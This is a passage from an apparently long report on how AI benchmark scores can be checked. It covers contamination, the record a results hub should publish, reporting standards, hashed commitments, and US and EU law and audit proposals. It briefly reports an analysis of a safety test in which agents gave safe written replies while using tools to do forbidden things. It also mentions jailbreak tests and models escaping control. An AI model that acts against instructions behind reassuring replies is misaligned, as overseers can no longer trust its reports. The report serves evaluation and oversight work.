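On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham suggests reading a high score on any benchmark only as a sign that the model should also do well on similar tasks, provided the developer didn't train on the test. Anything broader is the reader's guess. His colleague Tom Adamczewski points out that "similar" is hard to define. He says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer GPQA-style questions to affect the economy much more than such models did when they reached about 50%.

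### What the remedies cost

Private questions are the most direct protection against contamination. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports the best scores only on its private and semi-private sets. OpenAI also wants more privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

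Keeping a test private has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't rerun it or look for mistakes in it. The audits of SWE-bench Pro were possible because anyone can read its public tasks, and Desai and colleagues had to exclude benchmarks without public data. A private test can still contain faulty questions, as the mostly private FrontierMath did.

Fresh questions let a benchmark's owner be more open. The owner writes them after the model's training has ended, runs the test, and then publishes everything. Outsiders can check the questions and grading afterwards, but they have to trust that no developer saw the test beforehand. Once published, the questions can't reliably be reused, since later models may train on them. The next model needs a new set, which may be easier or harder, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

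New test sets are also slow and expensive to build. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

A public benchmark stays almost as open after a repair if its maintainers publish every change. But scores from before the repair no longer count, and the corrected answers can also end up in training data. The new scores also depend on which tasks the maintainers examine. If they removed only the faulty tasks that models fail, as an audit like OpenAI's first one would suggest, scores would rise and the lenient tests would remain. Outsiders can check for this only if the maintainers also publish the removed tasks and their reasons for removing them.

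The last option is to keep using an imperfect test and say so. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks. It deletes the later change history so that models can't look up the human solution, and it publishes its prompt. This doesn't make the test any less open. METR also says its findings are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models, and Adamczewski asks people who complain about the flaws to imagine having no benchmarks.

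How well a flawed test ranks models depends on the flaw. A task that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking intact. Contamination differs between models, so it can distort the ranking. A table of the four base models' ordinary scores would have put ERNIE five points ahead of its nearest rival without showing that ERNIE had memorized most of several tests.

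## What should a transparency hub publish so that others can check a score?

An outsider can check a published score at four levels, and each level needs more from the publisher than the one before:

1. **Trace** the score to its source. The reader needs a link to the original result, with the exact model, test and conditions.
2. **Recompute** it from the run log, the stored record of every prompt, answer, setting and grade. The reader also needs the rule that turned the grades into a percentage.
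3. **Rerun** the test. The tester needs the questions, the code, the settings and access to the same version of the model.
4. **Repeat** the test on new questions. The tester needs to know how the benchmark's writers chose and checked their questions, in enough detail to write a comparable set.

Tracing a score to its source takes a few minutes and catches copying errors, such as the Mythos 5 score that an aggregator listed under Fable 5. Recomputing the score from the published log catches discarded failures, lenient grading and arithmetic mistakes, and it costs little because nobody has to pay for the model to answer again. But if a developer ran the test ten times and published the log of the best run, only a rerun would reveal that the score was lucky.

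A rerun uses the same questions, so a model that has memorized them will do well again. New questions can reveal memorization if it raised the original score enough. For a model that scores around 85%, a drop of less than 7 points between two sets of 198 questions could be due to chance. The score could also drop because the new questions are harder. To check for this, testers can give both sets to several models whose training ended before either set came out.

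Run logs also help explain why a rerun gave a different result. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, the Stanford benchmarking project, and compared the results answer by answer, which revealed causes of disagreement that the percentages alone could not have. On one test, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official log had only empty answers from a model called Pythia, all graded zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

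### The record behind each score

To support the first three levels, a hub needs to publish the following fields for every score. The right-hand column gives an error or misleading comparison that each field would help a reader catch.

| Field | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Meta advertised an Arena rating for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it hadn't released |
| Effort level | The Claude Fable 5 family scored 11.5% or 30.9% on FrontierCode Diamond, depending on effort |
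| Safeguards and fallback | Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with another model's help and 55.6% without it |
| Benchmark version and omitted tasks | OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified |
| Prompt | A new template moved Mistral-7B's MMLU score by up to 24.6 points |
| Harness and scaffold code, with version | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another |
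| Tools | Fable 5 scored 57.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.8% with them |
| Sampling settings and limits on tokens, turns, time and memory | Strict server limits cost a Claude model 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Number of runs, including failed ones | Leaving out missing solutions cut one scaffold's lead from 15.6 points to 13.3 |
| Aggregation rule | The same 20 answers can give 45%, 50% or 75% |
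| Standard error | Claude Opus 5's lead of 7.9 points over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands could be chance |
| Grader | Two graders ranked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders on tau-bench |
| Contamination checks | ERNIE-5.5-Flash led three other models while able to recite most of several tests |
| Who ran the test and who paid | Two companies listed the same CritPt score, which came from a single run |
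| Sources of rivals' scores | OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with scores from a different harness |
| Date of the run | Fable 5 fell from 65.5% to 54.8% on APEX-SWE after Anthropic re-released it under the same name |
| Log of changes | OpenAI changed several of Astra's launch scores within hours |
| Run log | Wrong grades, which no summary can reveal |

The first field should give the model's exact version, not just its product name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card, from 2025, gives the codes of the two versions the company tested. In the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader who finds two scores for the same older model needs the version and date of each to tell whether the model has changed.

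Some fields can be filled in with one sentence. In the card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it ran a group of harmful-content tests without the system-level safeguards, so the results describe the model's own behavior, which may differ from what customers see. For effort, the *GPT-5.6* card gives more than the table above requires. It includes a curve of scores across effort levels, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering score.

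An empty field is ambiguous, so the record should distinguish "not applicable", "not disclosed" and "not known". Batzner and colleagues' format marks an unknown setting as missing rather than filling in the default, because a company can change its defaults.

When a score changes, the hub should keep the old value and add the new one with the time and reason for the change. In Batzner and colleagues' database, nobody can edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, and corrections go in alongside it. If OpenAI had done this on Astra's launch day, readers would not have needed archived copies of the page to find the changes.

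For each model, a hub should list every benchmark the developer ran before launch, with a reason for each missing score. Otherwise, a developer could publish only its five best results out of 20, and even perfect records of those five wouldn't reveal the omission. The list should also give the number of model variants tested, because the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants will look better than it is.

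### A real score, filled in

Epoch AI publishes more about its tests than most organizations, so the example here is its score of 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, ten points below Anthropic's own figure. The entries come from the hub's explanatory page. Details marked "not stated" are missing from that page, though the run log may include some of them.

| Field | Entry |
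|---|---|
| Model version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 22 October 2024 |
| Effort level | Not applicable |
| Safeguards and fallback | **Not stated** |
| Benchmark version and omitted tasks | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions; omissions **not stated** |
| Prompt | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, without solved examples; empty system prompt; wording in the published code |
| Harness and scaffold code | Inspect, with a lightly modified version of Inspect Evals' GPQA test; exact revision **not stated** |
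| Tools | **Not stated** |
| Sampling settings and limits | The API's default temperature; limits **not stated** |
| Number of runs | 16; failed requests **not stated** |
| Aggregation rule | Mean of all runs |
| Standard error | 3 points |
| Grader | Automatic; no credit unless the reply has "Answer:" and a letter |
| Contamination checks | **None stated** for this score, only a general warning |
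| Who ran it and who paid | Epoch AI; mainly grants and donations, not itemized by score |
| Sources of rivals' scores | Not applicable |
| Date of the run | **Not stated** |
| Log of changes | **Not stated** |
| Run log | Public |

This is already enough to check the standard error. For a single run of 198 questions, the formula gives 3.5 points. Averaging 16 runs should reduce that a little, so Epoch AI's figure of 3 points is plausible.

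Readers could also use the run log to check whether the ten-point gap arose because Epoch AI's strict format rule rejected correct answers. For the rule to lower the score by ten points, at least 317 of the 3,168 replies from the 16 runs would have to be in the wrong format, and anyone could count them. To check whether the prompt or the temperature caused the gap, an outsider would also need the same fields for Anthropic's run.

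The code revision is the most important detail missing for a rerun. Epoch AI says its published code is the same as, or extremely close to, the code it ran, and that it plans to link each run to the exact revision. Any difference is probably negligible on a multiple-choice test but could matter on an agent test.

### What existing hubs publish

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a hub with results from safety tests covering requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), hallucinations and conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the company would update the results periodically, whereas a system card describes a model at launch.

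Outsiders could rerun some of these tests, such as StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks. OpenAI also disclosed an important setting: the models answered factual questions without web access. But it described the grader for disallowed content only as a tool that scores answers automatically, and it published only some of its safety results. The hub was therefore more useful for following OpenAI's models over time than for checking a particular score.

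OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site now gathers the company's system cards and their addenda, such as a 29 October 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card. Readers can notice a change more easily from a dated addendum than from an unannounced edit, but they have to combine the documents themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the company's cards with a date for almost every one, but without describing what changed. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is listed as updated on 13 October 2026. The results table in the company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has a notes column and includes a rival model, Claude Sonnet 5. Both this card and the company's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refer readers to a separate page for the methods.

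One of these methods documents, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, covers several fields in a few lines. It reports Gemini's scores as pass@1 with default sampling settings unless otherwise noted, averaged over multiple trials on smaller benchmarks. Rivals' scores come from their developers, usually at the highest reasoning setting. These details help readers trace a score, but to rerun the evaluation they would also need the number of trials and a list of the smaller benchmarks.

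Of the three, only Epoch AI's hub lets outsiders recompute a score. It publishes logs for most of the tests Epoch AI runs, with every exchange, grade and token count, and visitors can download the scores as a table. The two exceptions are MATH Level 5, whose logs Epoch AI has withheld because of copyright discussions, and FrontierMath, for which it shows only the model's work on ten public problems.

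The comparison is a little unfair to the developers. Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 partly because they were convenient to run, and it has no model of its own to protect. OpenAI and Google also test for dangerous capabilities, and publishing logs of those tests could do harm. But that risk can't explain why settings are missing for ordinary programming or science tests. Anthropic's hub has the same problem, since it refers readers to the system card for most capability scores.

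### STREAM, a standard for hazardous subjects

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. The criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to inform
- how people built and graded the test
- how the testers drew out the model's best performance
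- the model's results
- human or other results to compare them with
- the conclusions

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. For the size of a test, the minimum is stating how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating how many questions the longer test had and how the developer chose which ones to use.

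STREAM also asks developers to state what score would change their conclusion, which the record above leaves out. In one of its sample answers, a developer states in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them and would call for more tests. Readers can then see whether the developer moved the threshold after getting the result.

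*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 can apply to one test.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly, best test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

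Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. None met the remaining seven, such as giving an example question, even though one of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that readers had no other way to judge. The reports came out before STREAM. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that the grading was partly subjective. Still, these were among the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

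Reed and colleagues also found a case where one missing explanation hid a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1, using a version in which the model had to choose one correct answer. The test's creator, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named its answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a reader who didn't know that OpenAI's format was easier could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

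STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well. It also counts only what is in the report itself, so Google DeepMind would get no credit for details on a separate methods page. McCaslin and colleagues want all the evidence in one place so that readers don't miss any of it. A hub could achieve the same by linking each score to its methods, provided old versions of the linked page remain available.

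### Standards for storing and displaying results

Every Eval Ever is a file format and a shared database for benchmark results. Each file describes one run in five blocks, which cover who reported it, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally every question and answer. Converters translate the output of three widely used harnesses, so testers don't have to fill in the files by hand.

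The format also requires a definition of the score. This matters for measures such as perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). Batzner and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B with one program and 8.79 with another. The total error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, but many records leave fields blank. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model. The database's format also works less well for images, audio, human votes and groups of agents.

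The *Evaluation Cards* format of Reuel and colleagues takes these files, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and presents the result to readers with four signals:

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the temperature and output limit are there; for agents, also the harness, test plan and limits | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry | An entry can be poor and still count |
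| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether two reports differ by more than 5% or used different settings | Ignores chance error |

The reproducibility signal is easy to meet for question-and-answer tests. A score passes if it is published with two settings, and one of them, the temperature, seems to make little difference to recent models. Almost all published scores still fail. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or rankings and only point out what is missing. This makes the format easier for developers to accept but puts less pressure on them.

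Masters and colleagues propose publishing the run log in a "rollout card". A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, including everything the model did and how its surroundings responded. The card combines these records with the exact rule behind each score and a "drops manifest", a list of what that rule leaves out. For example, if a score counts only final answers, the manifest lists the time each step took as left out.

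The 50 software projects that Masters and colleagues examined hide failed runs in three ways. Thirty-one drop them without a visible count, 11 count them in the score without any indication, and nine log them away from the score. (The total is 51 because one project does two of these.) A drops manifest would make all three practices visible.

Complete logs can also let others investigate questions that the original testers didn't ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published data from GAP, a safety test for agents. In 4,855 cases, the agent's written reply was safe, usually because it refused a harmful request. But in 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had also used its tools to do something forbidden, which readers could not have learned from a hub that published only the share of safe replies.

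None of the four standards covers everything in the record, but they complement each other fairly well. Every Eval Ever can hold most of the fields, a rollout card can hold the log and the scoring rule, and STREAM can hold the reasoning from score to conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* can then present this information to readers. Rollout cards don't stop a developer from choosing which results to release, as Masters and colleagues admit, so the list of every benchmark run is still necessary.

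### Reasons to hold details back

A run log contains every question, and questions on the open web can end up in training data. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they open a log. This stops ordinary web crawlers, but not a person who wants to copy the test.

For a private test, a hub can publish a table that identifies each question by number and scores each attempt 1 or 0. Without seeing the question text, outsiders can use the table to recompute the score and the standard error and to compare two models question by question. They can't check the grading without the answers. Reed and colleagues add that readers can learn a lot about a private test from a single example question while the rest stays secret.

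When a benchmark covers hazardous content, STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the outside body, which is better than trusting only the company that sells the model. The developer can also black out parts of an example question and still show how hard it is.

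Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a custom scaffold, but not the number of runs, the standard error or the date, which reveal almost nothing to a rival. If the scaffold is secret, the developer can give its name and version, mark the code "not disclosed" and add a second score from a public scaffold. The hub should state that outsiders can reproduce only the second score.

Rerunning a benchmark can cost more than most outsiders can pay, while publishing a copy of the finished log costs very little. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000. That is roughly $1.60 for each of about 230,000 results, but the estimate leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. One ARC-AGI-3 run of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000. Once a developer withdraws a model, the log may be the only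 evidence left for its score.

Preparing the record also takes staff time, often in the rushed weeks before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. The harness already stores most of the settings, so software can export them.

Most visitors to a hub will never read 18 fields, so *Evaluation Cards* has two views of the same record. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The 12 people Reuel and colleagues interviewed generally liked the format, but a systematic usability study is still to come. The details can be worth publishing even if few people read them. A handful of reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and everyone who relied on its scores benefited.

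### Checking a log without publishing it

Masters and colleagues distinguish five types of record: a full log, a redacted log, a gated log that only approved people can open, a summary derived from the log, and a bare description. A hub should label each record with its type. Gated logs suit private or hazardous tests best, because a reviewer can read the actual answers under an agreement not to copy them.

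A reviewer doesn't have to read everything. If 5% of the transcripts have a wrong grade, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an error occurs in 1% of transcripts, a reviewer needs to read about 300 for the same confidence. This works only if the reviewer picks the sample, because a developer could pick 60 good transcripts.

The developer could still alter the log before handing it over. A cryptographic commitment prevents this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The procedure has four steps:

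1. Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the questions, the settings and the grading rule.
2. With the score, it publishes a hash of every transcript.
3. The reviewer picks transcripts at random.
4. The developer hands them over, and the reviewer calculates their hashes and compares them with the published ones.

If a file is very short, such as a single grade, someone could discover its contents by hashing every possibility and seeing which hash matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string, called a salt, to each file before hashing it.

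I know of no leading developer that does this for benchmark scores.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a small version for AI graders. Each grader commits to a score before it is told which model wrote the answer, so it can't favor a model by name. Pardasani and Singh tested for such favoritism on 58 questions and found it in a few pairs of grader and model. With so many pairs compared, some of these results are probably due to chance. The method doesn't depend on these findings, and it would work without the blockchain that Pardasani and Singh use to store the hashes.

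The expectation that the protocol will reduce the need for outside reruns is too optimistic. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that the test was fair, or that the developer didn't run it ten times, commit to every log and reveal only the best. To prevent selective reporting, the developer has to announce the number of runs in the first step and account for all of them afterwards.

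### The minimum and the ideal

At a minimum, a hub should publish every field in the record except the full log and any secret code, and mark whatever is missing. For a simple test, this fits into a caption. Here is one with invented details:

> Example Model 2 (version of 3 November 2026) scored a mean of 85.2% on GPQA Diamond over five runs, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Each run used all 198 questions, and no requests failed. The model ran at high effort with safeguards on, no fallback and no tools, at the default temperature of 1.0 and with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The prompt, harness and automatic grader came from the linked revision of Inspect Evals. The developer paid for the runs and carried them out on 10 November 2026. Contamination was not checked. This entry includes no rivals' scores and has not changed since publication.

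Readers could use this, along with the table of right and wrong answers and the list of every benchmark run, to trace the score, check the arithmetic and attempt a rerun. It contains no benchmark questions, hazardous details or trade secrets, so a developer would need an unusual reason to withhold it.

Ideally, the hub would also publish the complete log, either openly or with restricted access, and the exact code. The developer would keep the tested version of the model available for a stated period, commit to the test plan in advance, and pay for a fresh set of questions that an outsider writes and runs.

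Few developers will do all of this for every score, and the most useful addition depends on the test. For an agent test, it is the log, because a rerun is expensive and the scaffold can change the result a lot. For an old public benchmark, it is the fresh questions, because a log can't show whether the model had already seen the answers. For a private test, it is a reviewer who can open a random sample of transcripts.

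## Who can require disclosure, and who audits it?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to publish its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Their rules on evaluations mostly concern catastrophic risk and require much less detail than an outsider needs to check a score.

| Law | Ordinary performance scores? | What the public sees | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
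| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | No | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | No | The same | Not required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Partly, in files for regulators | Summaries at most | Companies that sign the code usually need outside evaluators for the most powerful models |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | No | Risk assessments, their results and redacted audit reports | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |

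### California and New York

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each new frontier model. Most of what the report must contain is basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

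A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A virology test falls under the law if the developer uses it to assess such a risk, but GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Pro normally fall outside it.

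SB 53 doesn't require anyone to verify the results, and developers can apparently answer "not at all" when asked how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also sets no minimum detail for a summary. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI's comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses falls outside that ban because it was about ordinary performance.

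An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

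New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws require identical transparency reports. New York adds a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts.

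Both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. If he counted operations as the law does, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish risk results for most of its models that year, although the company publishes system cards anyway. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

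### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more evaluations but makes less of them public. Under Article 53, a company that offers a general-purpose model must document its tests of the model and their results, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and describe the methods and results in more detail. By default, this category includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

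The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including a few random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant tests. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

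An ordinary programming score and the method behind it may therefore be on file in Brussels, but a buyer can't read that file. The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Neither of the two state laws grants a power this strong, though the Act doesn't require the Commission to check every result.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would make audits compulsory. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later, a cosponsor was pushing for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

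The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In early November, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the act as proposed. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* says it is unclear what shape their AI legislation will take.

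The bill has two levels of outside checking. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They would also publish a redacted report. A developer with a weak framework could pass this audit by following that framework perfectly.

The second level would address that problem by requiring a government-licensed organization to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. That organization would report to the government at least every six months. The public would see less of this work because the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

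The bill would also require transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help a hub collect them, but the only test results they would have to include are again about catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws, and the responsible official could raise it but not lower it.

For now, federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise a provision that would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53.

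### Can the FTC act on a false score?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive advertising for almost any product. Its long-standing policy requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, such as a benchmark score, before making it. A phrase like "our most intelligent model" is closer to ordinary sales talk, which the FTC rarely pursues.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Lau and colleagues report that it demanded documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Marketing materials can include benchmark tables, so the inquiry could extend to performance claims, but the public reports describe an investigation centred on safety. The subpoenas are not a finding that either company broke the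 law.

The FTC can demand run logs that no rival or researcher could get. But it investigates one case at a time, usually long after buyers have acted on a claim, so it can't replace routine checks.

### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, though the researchers changed many of the indicators in between.

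Some results concern contamination. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic got no points on the three indicators for how it processes training data. The index's sample answers include removing overlap with test sets and searching for "canary strings", markers that benchmark writers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentions removing duplicates and classifying data, but the graders couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Anthropic said the purpose of each step was proprietary.

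Anthropic also declined to give the mix of languages in its training data. It pointed instead to the results it shares on MMMLU, a multilingual benchmark, but got no point for this. A good score on a multilingual test is hard to interpret without knowing what the model trained on.

The index has no legal force. A developer gets a point for disclosing something, whether or not anyone has checked that it is true.

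### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff interviews.

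The proposal rests on the view that publishing more information is not enough. Some details are confidential for good reasons, and others need an expert to interpret them. Public documents also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit supports:

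- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the recommended starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** require auditors to take even less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

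If a developer reports a low score on a private weapons test, an auditor who relies on the company's files could recompute the score and read a sample of the answers. But the auditor would need independent access to the company's computing records to find out whether it had left out a run with a higher score. This kind of check distinguishes the higher audit levels from the lower ones.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. An ordinary programming score would matter only where a safety claim depends on it. For example, Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 can't replace its research staff depends partly on a private engineering test.

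Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic's re-release of Fable 5 with a new classifier shows why. Some contributors to the proposal work at organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but the gaps it describes are real.

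### Crash tests and company accounts

Under another proposal, aimed at ordinary scores, independent non-profits would run the benchmarks in every launch announcement, using one standard method. At least a week before launch, the developer would give them API access to the finished model and tell them which tests to run. The non-profits would publish the results on launch day. If the developer wanted to use its own scaffold, they would test the model with both that scaffold and the standard setup, and report both scores. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, and no AI company would have a seat on the board.

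Developers could take a smaller step now by agreeing on how to run each public benchmark and publishing joint results for current and older models. Even one company's scores can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool, but tested the Claude 4 models on all 500 without that tool.

This proposal is modeled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The tests are voluntary, and manufacturers now take part because good ratings help them sell cars.

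Car crash tests are consistent because every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. An AI tester could likewise use the same scaffold, effort level and number of runs for every model. The comparison is weaker in three other respects.

First, a model can memorize the answers to a test, which a car can't do. Carmakers do design for tests, and Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But a car body strengthened for a crash test still protects people on the road, while a model that has memorized the answers may gain nothing outside the test. Independent testers would therefore need fresh or private questions as well as a standard method.

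Second, customers may not be using the model the testers received. The testers could rerun a simple test through the public API after launch. A gap of more than about 3.5 points between two runs of GPQA Diamond would need an explanation, but this check would not detect small changes.

Third, Euro NCAP decides what to test, while in this proposal the developer picks the benchmarks. The testers should therefore run a core set on every model and publish the full list of tests each developer requested.

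Company accounting is the other model for disclosure and auditing. The United States gradually developed common accounting rules after the crash of 1929, and in 2002, after scandals at Enron and other companies, it created a public board to oversee auditors. Financial auditors examine a company's records, which is closer to checking a run log than to rerunning a benchmark.

A financial auditor can compare a company's books with records from its banks and customers. When a developer runs a private test on its own servers, though, every record comes from the developer, and nobody outside the company has an independent copy. Published hashes and access to computing records can only partly make up for this.

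Crash tests are thus the better model for public benchmarks, where an outsider can repeat the whole measurement, while accounting is better for private and hazardous tests. Neither approach would fix a benchmark with broken tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro.

### Four objections

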